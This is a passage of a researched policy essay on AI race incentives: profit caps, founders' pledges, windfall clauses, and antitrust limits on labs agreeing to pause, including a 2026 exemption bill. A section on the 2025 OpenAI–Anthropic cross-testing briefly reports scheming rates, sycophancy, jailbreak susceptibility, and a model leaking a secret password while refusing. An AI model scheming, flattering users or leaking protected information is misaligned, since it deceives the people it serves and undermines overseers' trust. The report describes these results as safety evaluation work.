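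The cap could have weakened the incentive to win if investors expected an enormous success, but they would have kept everything from a merely very good result. OpenAI expected to create "orders of magnitude" more value than it would owe investors and staff. If it had created ten times as much, about 90% would have gone to the nonprofit. The nonprofit controlled OpenAI and would have received this excess, so it had its own reason to want OpenAI to win. Rivals had no claim on the money, and the cap didn't bind them.

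OpenAI removed the cap when it restructured in October 2025. According to eWeek's *OpenAI Restructures Into For-Profit Company, Retains Nonprofit Control*, SoftBank, a Japanese investment company, could have cut its investment from $30 billion to $20 billion if OpenAI had not converted. In place of the returns above the cap, the nonprofit received a 26% stake, then worth about $130 billion. Taylor (2025), in *Built to benefit everyone*, adds that the nonprofit will get more shares if the company reaches a valuation milestone. Not For Private Gain lists the value of that right as unspecified, and Mowshowitz, in *OpenAI Moves To Complete Potentially The Largest Theft In Human History*, doubts that OpenAI will honor it.

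The nonprofit now shares in a moderate success, which the cap didn't guarantee. But investors and staff have no limit on their gains, and apart from the milestone, the public's share doesn't grow with the size of the success. OpenAI's incentives have worsened for the extreme outcomes that a windfall clause is meant to cover.

### The Anthropic founders' pledge

Anthropic's seven co-founders have pledged to give away 80% of their equity. The company says they made the pledge at its founding, but it attracted wide attention only in January 2026, when Amodei published a letter about the dangers of AI. Fortune (2026) reported that the reason he gave was the risk of "a level of wealth concentration that will break society". He didn't present the pledge as a way to slow the race.

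Lichtenberg (2026), in *Anthropic's 7 co-founders are each worth $14 billion already*, calculates from Anthropic's filing to go public that the seven together own roughly 10% of the company. The pledge therefore covers about 8% of the company, which would be worth about $160 billion at the $2 trillion valuation that Wall Street estimates pointed to. The holders of the other 90% still have as much to gain from winning as before, whereas a company-wide cap would limit what every investor could earn.

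The founders run the company, so their incentives count for more than 8%. If they cared only about the money they kept, the pledge would cut the prize in the two-laboratory example from 100 to 20, far below the 49 at which care becomes the better choice. But people who promise their fortunes to good causes presumably care about those causes. A founder who values a donated dollar at more than about 36 cents kept still does better by hurrying. One who values donated and kept dollars equally has as strong a reason to win as before the pledge, because the donations come only if Anthropic succeeds.

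The pledge also leaves the founders' power intact. Anthropic's *Form S-1* (2026) describes a single share that carries 50.1% of the votes on matters put to stockholders generally. The founders hold it through a company they own. The share has no economic rights, so they can give away their money and keep that vote.

Anthropic has also made a company-level commitment, which can grow as in a windfall clause. Its *Investing in the public benefit* (2026), published on October 18, commits 5% of the company's shares to a public benefit fund, with 2% more possible for each 50% rise in the company's value. Token Runner's *Five Percent, If* (2026) calculates that the fund could reach about 11% if the share price rose to 3.4 times its level at the public offering. But Anthropic's board can decline any of these increases. The fund is a wholly owned subsidiary, and the board decides where the fund's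 money goes until the board approves another arrangement.

Anthropic counts roughly 20% of its shares as dedicated to the public good, including the founders' pledges and a program that matches employees' donations, according to ABC News' *Anthropic commits 5% of its stock to a new 'public benefit' fund* (2026). This is less than the 34% needed in the example, even when both labs value each other's donations fully. Anthropic also still faces pressure to keep up with its rivals. In *Anthropic Files Its S-1*, Mowshowitz (2026) interprets the filing to mean that Anthropic will lose to them unless it gets AI to improve AI.

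### Enforcement, investors and motives other than money

A company could escape a windfall clause through loopholes or creative accounting, or refuse to pay. O'Keefe and colleagues think careful drafting and monitoring would help with the loopholes, but they don't expect the clause alone to stop a company determined to break it. In a race, a clause based on profits could even encourage spending on speed, because a company that spends all its revenue on chips and training reports no profit and owes nothing. Giving shares to an independent body in advance would avoid this problem and be harder to undo.

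Some critics would prefer that governments tax the windfall. O'Keefe and colleagues accept that a tax might be better overall, but they point out that a windfall clause needs only the consent of companies and can spread money across borders. As a measure against the race, a tax has the advantage of binding every company in a country, including those that would never sign a clause, but it would not bind competitors abroad.

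Investors are harder to persuade now than they would have been in 2019. O'Keefe and colleagues argued that US law allows directors to sign because courts judge a commitment by its expected cost when the company makes it. For a company with a 1% chance of earning the $5 trillion in their example, they put that cost at about $649 million, some 60% more than the largest corporate cash donor gave in 2015. With a 50% chance, the same calculation gives about $32 billion. The expected cost therefore rises as a windfall becomes more likely, which is also when the promise starts to matter, and SoftBank's terms suggest how investors respond.

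Even a generous and enforceable clause covers only the part of the prize that is money. Bova and colleagues assume that the whole prize can be divided, but a lab can't hand over half the prestige of being first, and it may not want to share the power that comes with the technology. Suppose only 60 of the 100 points in the two-laboratory example are money and the winner keeps the rest. The share of the money it must pay the loser then rises from 21% to 34%. If money makes up less than about 41 points, haste remains the better choice even when the labs split the money equally.

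O'Keefe and colleagues hope that spreading the profits from AI internationally would make countries less hostile in competing for its benefits. That might work where the rivalry is about wealth, but a government that sees AI as a matter of national security and fears a rival's military advantage would be little safer with a share of that rival's profits.

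## What antitrust law says about rival laboratories agreeing on safety

Assisting a rival lab, pooling profits with it or slowing down together requires a deal between competitors. In the United States, such deals come under antitrust law, which exists largely to stop companies from agreeing to compete less. Section 1 of the Sherman Act of 1890, the main rule on agreements, prohibits "every contract, combination ..., or conspiracy, in restraint of trade".

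Section 1 of the Sherman Act applies only to agreements. A lab that decides by itself to hold back a model does not violate it, and courts don't treat rivals as conspirators merely because they watch and copy each other's decisions. But an unwritten understanding could count as an agreement, even one reached over dinner between two chief executives that neither will release a model before spring.

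Almost every contract restrains trade in some way, so courts read the law as forbidding only unreasonable restraints. They condemn some kinds of agreement "per se", without asking what the companies hoped to achieve or whether the agreement did harm. These usually include price fixing, dividing up customers and limiting output. Courts judge most other agreements under the "rule of reason", weighing how an agreement helps competition against how it harms it.

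Courts treat agreements to limit output harshly because they can do the same damage as price fixing. If all the dairies in a town agree to sell less milk, the price goes up even if they never discuss it. For frontier AI developers, output includes new models and access to them, so an agreement to hold back a model looks at first sight like the dairies' agreement.

Felstead notes, however, that judges may decline to condemn an agreement outright if they have little experience with that type of arrangement, or if the product couldn't exist without some cooperation, as with a sports league whose teams need common rules. Labs could argue that courts have little experience with safety pauses. The second exception fits them less well, because they already sell AI models without such agreements.

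The Justice Department and the Federal Trade Commission (FTC) can both bring civil antitrust cases, and the Justice Department can also bring criminal ones. State attorneys general can sue too, as can private plaintiffs, who can collect triple damages if they win. A lab would therefore still face legal risk even if it persuaded the current administration that its intentions were good.

### The safety defense in *Professional Engineers*

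In *National Society of Professional Engineers v. United States* (1978), the U.S. Supreme Court considered a safety argument for restraining competition. The Society's code of ethics banned competitive bidding. Engineers could not quote a price until a client had chosen them, so clients could not compare prices first. The Society argued that pressure to offer the lowest price would lead to inferior work and endanger the public.

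The trial court never examined whether price competition had made engineering less safe, and the Supreme Court held that it didn't have to, because the rule of reason concerns only an agreement's effect on competition. The Court called the Society's defense "nothing less than a frontal assault on the basic policy of the Sherman Act". Congress had already decided in favor of competition, and an industry that wants an exemption has to ask Congress, which had exempted farm cooperatives and insurance, among others. In the Court's view, an exception for dangerous products would amount to repealing the law, because so many products, including cars, drugs and aircraft parts, can cause serious harm.

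The case for slowing an AI race closely resembles the Society's argument in *Professional Engineers*. Both hold that companies should compete less because competition pushes them to cut safety. A lab could present far better evidence than the engineers did and still lose, because a court following that decision would not consider whether competition in AI does more harm than good.

Felstead (2026), in *Can Frontier AI Labs Lawfully Agree to Pause?*, suggests that judges could be more lenient with AI labs because the risks from frontier AI are catastrophic and fall largely on people who aren't parties to any transaction. The 1978 decision assumed that buyers who can choose between offers will get safer products as well as cheaper ones, which is a weak assumption when the people in danger aren't the buyers. But the Court refused to make an exception in that case even though a collapsing bridge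 also kills people who never hired an engineer.

The opinion leaves more room for restraints that are a minor part of a larger, lawful deal. It discusses a 1711 case in which an English court upheld a bakery seller's promise not to compete with the buyer in the same area for a limited time. The promise made the bakery easier to sell. In a footnote, the Supreme Court adds that courts have upheld marketing restrictions related to product safety, provided the restrictions have no anticompetitive effect.

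Labs that held back their models for two weeks to finish a joint test might be able to use this reasoning. It would help much less with an open-ended pause, because the restraint is itself the purpose of the agreement.

### Which kinds of cooperation are risky

Felstead's analysis supports most of the following ranking, though the details of a particular deal could move it up or down.

| What the labs do | Legal risk | Main reason |
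|---|---|---|
| One lab publishes its safety research | Very low | It involves no agreement with a rival |
| Labs share information about threats | Low | Attack methods reveal little about prices or release plans |
| Labs test each other's models | Low for released models, higher for unreleased ones | Early access can reveal a rival's plans |
| Labs adopt a common safety standard | Low to moderate | The risk grows if the standard keeps products off the market |
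| Labs agree to delay a release | High | Customers get a product later than they otherwise would |
| Labs agree to pause training | Highest | The agreement holds back every product that the training would have led to |

Sharing information can be a problem because two companies that know each other's planned prices or release dates may compete less hard, even without an agreement. Sharing technical safety findings mostly doesn't have this effect. Felstead thinks laboratories are unlikely to raise serious concerns by testing each other's models, sharing incident reports or jointly building models for safety research, and that courts would probably uphold most such projects under the rule of reason.

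A stricter common standard carries more antitrust risk. If labs adopt the same test for bioweapons knowledge, each can still decide what to do about a bad result. If they also agree not to release any model that fails, the standard starts to limit output.

Good motives don't make it legal for rivals to fix prices or divide markets. Felstead gives the example of two labs that set a minimum price for their safest models to pay for safety research, and of two that split the market to avoid duplicating work, with one taking business customers and the other consumers. Courts would usually condemn both agreements outright.

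The agreements that would do most to calm a race carry the highest legal risk. Publishing research or sharing attack methods may make AI safer, but it barely changes what a lab gains by being hasty. Binding promises by two labs to be careful as long as the other is would reduce that gain much more, but they carry more antitrust risk because they are agreements between competitors.

### A pause by one lab, by agreement or by law

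Felstead examines several versions of a scheme by Jide Alaga and Jonas Schuett. In the scheme, developers test frontier models for dangerous capabilities. If a model fails, its developer stops work on it, and the other developers stop work on similar models. They resume once they have dealt with the danger and met preset safety thresholds. The versions differ in which parties make which commitments.

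If each lab decides for itself whether to pause, perhaps under public pressure, there is no agreement and therefore little legal risk. But a lab that pauses alone may only let a rival take the lead.

In 2026 Anthropic said publicly that it expected to slow down or pause if other developers near the frontier verifiably did the same. Such a statement isn't an agreement by itself, but it could become part of one if rivals responded and the companies settled on common conditions. It is unclear at what point a court would find that an agreement existed. The lawsuit *Buist v. Anthropic* already challenges the joint slowdown proposed in September 2026.

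Unlike a lone pause, a formal pausing agreement could hold back every lab that signed, but courts might condemn it outright. Felstead points out that the features that would make it work would also prove the case against it. Labs need to know what triggers the pause, how they will check on each other and what happens to a lab that cheats. Writing down these terms would document an agreement to limit output.

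A version with a shared auditor is meant to avoid this. Each lab signs a separate contract with the auditor, which tells all of them to pause when any lab's model fails a test. Felstead considers this more defensible, especially if the auditor is independent and the tests leave it no discretion. But one company's failed test would still hold back another's products, and the labs would have known that when they signed. Even if a court applied the rule of reason because of the auditor's role, *Professional Engineers* would limit how far the labs could rely on safety to justify the pause.

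If a statute orders the pause, most of the antitrust problem disappears, because obeying the law isn't a conspiracy. Antitrust law generally protects joint efforts to influence the government, so rival labs can lobby Congress together for a rule that they couldn't safely adopt by agreement. Felstead saw no sign in June 2026 that Congress was about to pass such a statute.

A government request gives less protection than an order. Just Security's *Antitrust Uncertainty and AI Security Collaboration* discusses a 2026 executive order that called for a "voluntary" 30-day government review before the release of new frontier models. Several companies might be willing to allow a longer review, but each might worry about falling behind if it did so alone. If they agreed to wait together, a court could treat the agreement as a limit on output, even though its purpose was to help the government.

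European Union law is similar in outline. It prohibits agreements that restrict competition, but can allow one that promotes technical or economic progress if consumers get a fair share of the benefit. A 2023 regulation automatically exempts many joint research projects, though generally not agreements to limit output. Hua and Belfield, in *AI & Antitrust*, examine cooperation strategies that range from sharing windfall profits to assisting a rival, and conclude that labs should be able to avoid serious problems if they structure the cooperation carefully. Joint safety research fits the European exception fairly well, but a pause would be harder to justify because the labs would have to show that stopping work promotes progress.

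### What the labs have done without an exemption

Frontier developers have cooperated longest through the Frontier Model Forum, an industry body launched in July 2023. Its members are Amazon, Anthropic, Google, Meta, Microsoft and OpenAI. Neither SpaceXAI nor any startup has joined.

In March 2025 the members signed an agreement to share information about frontier AI risks. Frontier Model Forum's *FMF Announces First-Of-Its-Kind Information-Sharing Agreement* describes a year of work with the companies' experts and lawyers to define its scope and legal protections. The agreement covers three kinds of information:

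- weaknesses in models, such as jailbreaks, which are prompts that get around a model's safeguards
- attempts to break into models or manipulate them
- capabilities that could cause large-scale harm, for instance in cyberattacks or biological weapons

According to the Frontier Model Forum's *Information Sharing, Incident Reporting, and Incident Response for Frontier AI Risks* (2026), companies that receive information may use it only for listed safety and security purposes, such as improving their tests or strengthening their safeguards. This restriction helps with antitrust law because it makes the agreement harder to use as cover for commercial coordination.

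The Frontier Model Forum's *Progress Update*, from February 2026, reports that members have shared security vulnerabilities, collections of jailbreaks and improved safety protocols. The Forum says this sharing led to concrete improvements at member companies, but it hasn't described them in enough detail for outsiders to judge how much difference they made.

Reports of dangerous capabilities are the part of the agreement most likely to affect the race. When a developer warns that its new model can carry out advanced cyberattacks, rivals also learn something about how far that developer has got. In the model by Armstrong and colleagues, such knowledge can lead teams to take more risks. A report about a jailbreak reveals much less about who is ahead.

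OpenAI and Anthropic went further in the summer of 2025, when each ran its own safety tests on the other's models. OpenAI (2025) tested Claude Opus 4 and Claude Sonnet 4, while Anthropic tested GPT-4o, GPT-4.1, o3 and o4-mini. Both companies relaxed some external safeguards that would have interfered with the tests. They published their results together in August.

OpenAI's tests covered four areas:

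| Area | What OpenAI found |
|---|---|
| Following the developer's instructions when a user tries to override them | The Claude models did slightly better than o3 and clearly better than OpenAI's other models |
| Resisting jailbreaks | The Claude models did less well than o3 and o4-mini |
| Avoiding false statements | The Claude models refused to answer as many as 70% of the questions; o3 and o4-mini refused less often but made more false statements |
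| Scheming | o3 and Sonnet 4 had the lowest rates |

In one test, OpenAI gave each model a password and tried to get the model to reveal it. Opus 4, Sonnet 4 and o3 all had perfect scores. In a separate example, Opus 4 recognized a trick and reasoned that it should not reveal the password, but then repeated it while explaining why it would refuse.

Anthropic also found problems in OpenAI's models. Techzine's *Anthropic and OpenAI publish joint alignment tests* (2025) reports that o3 behaved most robustly, while GPT-4o, GPT-4.1 and o4-mini were more willing to help with misuse. According to Engadget's *OpenAI and Anthropic conducted safety evaluations of each other's AI systems*, Anthropic found some sycophancy (excessive agreement with the user) in every model it tested except o3. Neither company found a model that seemed seriously misaligned.

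The exercise showed that two close competitors could test each other's models and publish unflattering results. The results don't support a ranking of the two companies. OpenAI warned that it knew its own models better and had different access to its rival's. It had also built some of its tests around weaknesses in its own models, which could make the Claude models look better by comparison.

But it had little effect on the race. The models were already public, so the results could not delay their release, and OpenAI had launched GPT-5 by the time the results came out. Felstead (2026), in *How Antitrust Can Promote AI Safety Collaborations*, suggests that the companies may have left out unreleased models for fear of antitrust scrutiny. That's plausible, but they also had ordinary commercial reasons to keep unreleased models from a competitor.

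### How much does antitrust law deter cooperation?

Developers have complained about antitrust uncertainty for years. In 2024 Anthropic asked US regulators for guidance on what safety coordination the law permits, and OpenAI and Google DeepMind have also called for government action. Just Security adds that employees of leading developers often cite their lawyers' concerns off the record.

These complaints are weaker evidence than they look. Companies benefit from clearer protection whether or not they would use it for safety, and blaming the law is easier than admitting that they don't want to help a rival. The Just Security article also comes from people with a stake in the question. They developed a proposal for an exemption through the Law Reform Institute, which later advised the sponsors of the 2026 bill on AI security cooperation. They acknowledge, though, that competition and personal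 rivalries may also hold the companies back.

In a 2024 analysis quoted by Just Security, the Institute for Law & AI predicted that without guidance or a safe harbor (a rule that protects defined kinds of cooperation from antitrust liability), cautious company lawyers would be "unlikely to allow any significant cooperation or communication between rank and file employees". A researcher who finds a flaw that probably affects a rival's model might not call a colleague there if the call first needs a legal review. The prediction was too pessimistic for members of the Forum, whose agreement has since given them an approved channel for some of these exchanges, but it may still hold for companies outside the Forum.

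The two-laboratory example suggests why legal risk easily deters small projects. A binding agreement to be careful raises each lab's payoff by 30, from 12.5 to 42.5, so the labs would accept considerable legal risk to make one. A joint test that raises each lab's expected payoff by 1 would not justify even a modest chance of years in court, although the legal case against it is much weaker.

The most convincing evidence concerns distillation, which means training one AI model on the outputs of another. US developers accuse Chinese labs of doing this on an industrial scale to copy their models. According to Just Security, the Forum's executive director, Chris Meserole, testified that its members had to be cautious under antitrust law "to even have a conversation about how to identify distillation". He said the same concerns had kept them from discussing how to counter it at all.

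Commercial rivalry doesn't explain this silence well, because every US developer loses if a competitor abroad can copy its model cheaply, so they all have a business reason to work together. They still hadn't discussed countermeasures, which suggests that their fear of antitrust law was real. Whether the same fear explains the lack of joint slowdowns is less clear, since those would cost the companies money even if they were legal.

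Cybersecurity also provides a precedent. In 2014 the Justice Department and the FTC found that some companies were reluctant to share information about cyber threats because their lawyers had warned them about antitrust law. The agencies enforce that law and had no obvious reason to exaggerate the problem.

### The clearance tools that already exist

US law offers companies several ways to reduce their antitrust risk before they cooperate. The broadest is the National Cooperative Research and Production Act (NCRPA), which Congress passed in 1984 to encourage joint research and later widened. Under the act, courts must judge qualifying joint ventures by the rule of reason, which weighs their effects on competition, instead of treating them as automatically illegal. If the companies notify the Justice Department and the FTC, they can also limit any damages to the actual harm instead of three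 times that amount.

Felstead thinks the NCRPA would probably cover labs that design tests together or exchange technical benchmarks. But its main protection applies to people making or carrying out a contract, which doesn't suit a researcher who needs to warn a rival immediately. The Act also excludes agreements that restrict the marketing or distribution of a participant's products, so it probably wouldn't protect a pause. The 2026 bill would extend protection to some coordinated delays.

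A company can describe its plan to the Justice Department and ask for a business review letter. The Department may say that it has no present intention to sue, say that it will sue, or decline to state its position. A favorable answer doesn't prevent the Department from suing later, and it doesn't bind states or private plaintiffs. The FTC similarly gives advisory opinions on proposed conduct. Just Security objects that both procedures often take months.

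Until December 2024, when the agencies withdrew them, companies could also consult the agencies' 2000 guidelines on collaboration between competitors. Under the guidelines, officials presumed some research projects lawful if at least three other independent efforts could serve as close substitutes. The largest labs might have struggled to meet that condition, but they could still use the guidelines to see how officials would analyze a deal.

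The agencies opened an inquiry into new guidance in February 2026 and took comments until May 21, according to the Justice Department's *DOJ and FTC Extend Deadline for Public Comment* (2026). The Competitive Enterprise Institute, a free-market think tank, was among the groups that asked for guidance on AI. It wants a safe harbor for safety and security work, partly because that would reduce the need for regulation. The agencies had not issued guidance on AI security cooperation when Just Security published its article, some time after July 23.

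No frontier developer appears to have used any of these procedures to clear a safety project. Felstead wrote in November 2025 that none had yet asked for a business review. Just Security discusses the NCRPA and both kinds of agency opinion but mentions no developer that had used them. A wider industry group could, however, have filed under the NCRPA without attracting much attention.

This makes the companies' complaints about uncertainty somewhat less persuasive. A procedure that takes months is too slow for an urgent threat, but it would be fast enough for a standing program in which labs test each other's models every year. The Forum's members spent a year preparing their agreement anyway. Felstead offers one reason for not asking. The Justice Department might decline to state its intentions, leaving the labs more exposed than before they asked. A lab could still have taken that risk to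 find out whether it was allowed to let a rival test an unreleased model.

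## The 2026 bill to exempt AI security cooperation from antitrust law

In *Professional Engineers*, the Supreme Court left it to Congress to grant exemptions from antitrust law. On July 23, 2026, Senators Adam Schiff (D-California) and Jim Banks (R-Indiana) introduced a bill to create one for AI, the *Collaboration on Adversarial Threats and Security Risks Act* (S. 5105). Representatives Bob Latta (R-Ohio) and George Whitesides (D-California) led the House version, H.R. 9914.

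The sponsors presented the bill mainly as a defense against Chinese labs that copy American models by distillation. Their summary, *The Collaboration on Adversarial Threats and Security Risks Act*, from the Office of Sen. Adam Schiff, cites Anthropic's discovery that Chinese labs had used roughly 24,000 fraudulent accounts to collect more than 16 million exchanges with its models. Under "What Companies Can Do", it lists only sharing threat information and assistance. But the bill also protects agreements between rivals to delay or limit AI models.

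### Who and what the bill covers

The exemption would apply to "non-Federal entities", a term from a 2015 cybersecurity law. The term includes companies, nonprofits, and state and local governments, but not foreign powers. A cloud provider or an outside testing group could therefore join an agreement between frontier developers.

The cooperation must concern at least one of six risks. These are the potential for AI to:

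- fall into the hands of China, Russia, Iran or North Korea, or an entity one of them controls, in a way that seriously threatens national security
- substantially help someone develop or use a chemical, biological, radiological, nuclear or offensive cyber weapon
- disrupt critical infrastructure badly enough to affect security or public health
- make it much harder for its developer or a government to monitor it, contain it or shut it down
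- improve itself or other AI in a way that creates a substantial risk of any of these outcomes
- be vulnerable to unauthorized access that creates such a risk or benefits one of the four countries

This list covers misuse and loss of control fairly well. It leaves out job losses and ordinary errors, and a general worry that AI is advancing too fast would not qualify either.

Companies must also act for the "exclusive purpose" of dealing with such a risk, although the bill allows an "insubstantial" part of what they do to serve other purposes. The exemption covers federal antitrust law and, through another definition from the 2015 law, state antitrust law that is consistent with federal law. European law would still apply to labs that sell in Europe.

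### How far it protects a slowdown

The bill has separate rules for sharing information and for holding back AI:

| | Sharing information or assistance | Agreeing to delay or limit AI |
|---|---|---|
| Written notice to the Justice Department | Not required | Required before the delay or limit begins |
| Government approval | Not required | Not required |
| Maximum length | None | None |
| Explicit ban on price fixing, dividing markets and boycotts | Yes | No |
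| Who must prove that the exemption applies | The companies | The companies |

The second column covers release, deployment and use as well as development and training, so it would protect an agreement to pause training, the kind that carries the highest antitrust risk under current law. The notice goes to the head of the Justice Department's Antitrust Division and must describe the specific risk and the scope of the restriction, but the companies don't have to wait for an answer.

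The Department would also have to withhold the notice from the public, and could use it only to seek a court order against the companies. There is some reason for the secrecy, since a notice might describe a dangerous capability that nobody has yet learned to control. But customers and smaller developers might never learn that the leading labs had agreed to slow down, which would make it hard for them to challenge the agreement.

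The sponsors' summary lists price fixing, market allocation, boycotts and monopolization as still illegal, but the bill's clause keeping them illegal mentions only the information-sharing part. This probably makes little difference for price fixing, because an agreement on prices doesn't delay or limit a model for security reasons.

Boycotts are more of a problem because the bill doesn't require companies to limit their own AI. Several labs and a cloud provider might agree to deny computing power to a reckless rival and argue that the exemption applies because they were limiting the rival's training. The sponsors may not have intended this, and courts usually read antitrust exemptions narrowly.

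If someone sues, the companies must show that they more likely than not acted in good faith and solely for the purpose the bill allows. A company that can't show this loses the exemption and faces the usual antitrust liability. The Attorney General can also ask a court to stop cooperation that qualifies for the exemption, by showing that it is reasonably likely to increase the covered risks overall.

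Neither test measures how much the agreement harms customers. In *Professional Engineers*, the Supreme Court refused to consider whether less competition would make the public safer. Under the U.S. Senate bill, a court would consider security and largely ignore the harm to competition.

### Two laboratories share evidence of an attack

Suppose lab A finds 5,000 accounts sending its model similar prompts, in a pattern that looks like distillation for the Chinese government. It gives lab B the account details and prompts, and lends B two engineers for a week. The bill would protect this, because it covers assistance such as staff, software and hardware as well as information. A wouldn't need to notify the Justice Department first, so a researcher could warn B the same day.

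A might not know who was behind the accounts. The bill defines a risk as a potential for harm, so a reasonable suspicion would probably be enough. If it turned out that a private company with no link to any of the four governments was behind them, A would have a weaker case. It might have to argue that a copy of its model would be dangerous no matter who had it, for instance because it could help design a weapon.

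B could use the information only for security and would need reasonable internal controls, such as keeping it from its sales team. If B's sales team used A's account list to look for customers, B would lose its protection. A would probably keep its protection, because this condition applies to the company that receives the information. The labs also couldn't exchange information about prices or costs.

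It's less clear what would happen if A and B agreed to ban the accounts together. A joint refusal to serve customers can count as a boycott, which the information-sharing part doesn't permit. Each lab could decide on its own whether to ban the accounts. Or they could notify the Justice Department and rely on the bill's second part by treating the ban as a limit on the use of AI.

### Four laboratories hold back a class of models

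Suppose four labs find that their next models can break into well-defended networks without human help. They agree that for six months they won't release any model that passes a certain hacking test, while software companies fix the flaws the models have found and the labs build safeguards. Under current law, a court might rule this agreement illegal without considering the reasons for it.

Under the bill, the labs would send the Justice Department a written notice naming the risk of offensive cyber weapons and describing the models they would hold back. They could begin holding back the models as soon as they sent the notice.

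A customer who found out could still sue. The labs would then need evidence of their purpose, such as the test results and safety work from the six months. An email from an executive at the weakest lab welcoming the chance to catch up would weaken their case. The bill leaves unclear whether all four labs would lose their protection if one had mixed motives.

Even honest labs would benefit financially from such a deal. In the two-laboratory example, mutual caution raises each lab's payoff by 30. Of this, 20 comes from a lower risk of losing 100 in a disaster, and 10 comes from a better chance of collecting the prize. A plaintiff could argue that the labs' real motive was the better chance at the prize.

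The Attorney General might argue that the delay made the world less safe, perhaps because a less careful developer was about to release an equally capable model. That argument would be stronger against a pause in training. If the best outsider was eight months behind and kept working, a six-month pause could cut the lead to two months, and in the model by Armstrong and colleagues, a leader with a smaller lead takes more risk. A delay in release shrinks the lead less because the labs can keep improving their models in private.

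A court that agreed with the Attorney General could end the delay, but labs that had proved their good faith and exclusive purpose would still be protected from damages.

The exemption would remove the legal obstacle to a slowdown, but the labs would still have to trust and check each other. The bill requires no inspections and sets no penalty for a lab that breaks its promise. The labs could write inspections and penalties into their agreement, and the bill's information-sharing part might protect the exchange of test results they would need to check each other.

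The bill could also help with some of the antitrust problems in OpenAI's assist clause. Under the bill, OpenAI could lend staff and computers to a rival for security work and agree to limit its own training. Helping the rival build AGI, or accepting the rival's payment to leave the market, would be much harder to fit within the bill's exclusive-purpose requirement.

### The defense bill and the "moat-digging" reply

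Congress almost always passes an annual defense policy bill, so legislators often attach measures to it that might not pass alone. *Senators sought to add AI antitrust exemption to defense bill* (Gold, 2026) reports that senators had secured a narrow AI exemption in that legislation earlier in 2026. By mid-September, the exemption appears to have been dropped during negotiations.

The administration had already shown interest in cooperation against foreign copying. In an April 2026 memo quoted by the Competitive Enterprise Institute (2026), White House science adviser Michael Kratsios promised to help companies coordinate against distillation. A week earlier, Omeed Assefi, the acting head of the Antitrust Division, had been more guarded. Semafor's *DOJ antitrust chief wants US to be AI giant* (2026) reports that he wanted America to be a giant in AI but also wanted to keep companies from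 breaking the law when they share information and collaborate.

In September, Anthropic's CEO, Dario Amodei, called for an exemption that would let rivals coordinate a slower pace of development. AI companies asked Congress and federal regulators for a broad exemption. According to Law360's *Trump Admin Calls AI Giants' Exemption Bid 'Moat-Digging'*, the administration responded that the companies were digging a moat, a barrier that protects established companies from challengers.

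FTC Chairman Andrew Ferguson made much the same objection on September 15, stressing that this was his personal opinion. He said that "all of my alarm bells go off" when companies ask for regulation and an antitrust exemption at the same time (Godoy, 2026, *FTC chair suspicious of calls for AI antitrust exemptions*). Regulation could keep new companies out, and the exemption would then let the established ones stop competing.

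Two Republican senators rejected an exemption the same day at a hearing of the Judiciary Committee, which normally handles antitrust bills. According to a Politico report reposted in *Smackdown for AI companies seeking ‘antitrust exemption’* (Mark, 2026), Josh Hawley said there was "no world" in which he would let three or four of the most powerful companies in history collude. Ted Cruz suggested that companies should stop if they fear they are about to destroy the world. But a lab that stops alone may let its rivals take the lead.

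These critics were responding to the wider request, not the details of the July bill. Their objection applies mainly to the bill's second part, which would allow much of what the companies wanted. A bill limited to sharing information would probably have a better chance of passing, since it would serve the administration's aim of countering distillation, but it would do much less to slow the race.

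The July bill had a fairly wide range of supporters, but not many of them. Sen. Adam Schiff's office lists Google and Encode AI, whose staff are behind the Not For Private Gain campaign, among the supporters. The American Institute of Physics' bill tracker page, *Collaboration on Adversarial Threats and Security Risks Act of 2026* (2026), lists one Republican co-sponsor in the Senate, and five Republicans and four Democrats in the House.

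As of early December 2026, neither chamber appears to have passed the bill. Separate Senate talks on a bipartisan AI safety bill had stalled by late September, according to *Bipartisan AI safety talks stall out in Senate* (Everett and Gold, 2026). If the exemption doesn't pass before the current Congress ends on January 3, 2027, its sponsors will have to introduce it again.

### A safe harbor, guidance or neither

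The FTC and the Justice Department could give companies some of the same clarity without waiting for Congress. One reason they gave for withdrawing their old guidelines on collaboration was that the guidelines didn't cover technologies such as AI. They opened an inquiry in February 2026, but it doesn't appear to have produced new guidelines, and in November antitrust experts were still asking them for guidance on AI safety.

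The Competitive Enterprise Institute asked for a safe harbor in its comment to the inquiry. It says the agencies' 2014 statement on sharing cybersecurity information deals with technical details, such as attackers' internet addresses, but doesn't adequately cover newer problems such as jailbreaks and poisoned training data.

One of its examples is Project Glasswing, in which Anthropic gave companies including Apple, Google and Microsoft a preview of its Mythos model so they could find and fix flaws in their software. At least one antitrust specialist warned that even this defensive coalition risked violating the Sherman Act.

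This is a good argument for protecting research and warnings about threats, but it gives little support to a pause. The Institute endorses limits proposed by Alden Abbott, a former FTC general counsel, who would deny protection to "naked" agreements on output, which serve no wider joint project. In a comment published by the Mercatus Center, Abbott asks the agencies to presume that joint AI research benefits competition if the companies limit it to activities such as research, testing and validation. An agreement made only to hold models back wouldn't qualify.

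Most of the antitrust experts polled by the U.S. Chamber of Commerce, a business lobby, also preferred guidance to an exemption. The Chamber asked them about rivals that agree to slow or coordinate the release of new capabilities. Its *AI & Antitrust: The Bounds of Safety Cooperation* (2026) reports their answers anonymously and without numbers, so readers can't tell how large the majority was.

One respondent said industries have long used safety as a cover for standards that harm competition. Others doubted that Congress could write a sensible general rule, and some suggested that the Justice Department instead answer requests for business review letters promptly. Agencies can also change guidance more easily than Congress can repeal a law, which is useful in a fast-moving field.

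However, guidance doesn't bind courts, states or private plaintiffs, and it can't overrule *Professional Engineers*. One of the Chamber's respondents warned that this decision may prevent agencies from weighing safety benefits against harm to competition at all. So guidance may be enough for joint testing and threat reports, where existing law is already fairly permissive, but labs that wanted to pause together would still take a large legal risk.

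In *How to Govern the Pacing of the AI Frontier*, Hanley and Rao (2026) call the industry's request for an antitrust exemption a ruse. They propose a structure for safety talks that labs could use until the federal government provides real leadership. Talks could help labs agree on what the dangers are and what they want the government to do. But if the labs agreed in those talks to slow down, they would need an exemption or a government order to be reasonably safe from a lawsuit.

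Aidan Gomez, the CEO of the AI company Cohere, objects that a few aligned companies would write the rules for everyone else. The bill does little to prevent this. Four labs could choose a danger test that suited their own models without consulting smaller developers or letting them join. They couldn't directly force outsiders to follow the test, but customers and regulators might treat it as the industry standard.

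### Does competition protect the public?

Many opponents of an exemption think competition protects the public by spreading power. If several companies offer similar models, no single company can set the price or decide what AI will do for people, and customers can leave a company that treats them badly. Rivals also have a reason to expose each other's failures.

It's debatable how widely competition spreads power in frontier AI. *Federal Trade Commission Chairman Sees AI Antitrust Risks Upstream* (Broadband Breakfast, 2026) reports that in August Ferguson called competition among model developers "pretty ferocious" and saw bigger risks to competition in chips, electricity and construction. But a few companies can compete fiercely and still hold most of the power if few others can afford the computers needed to develop frontier models.

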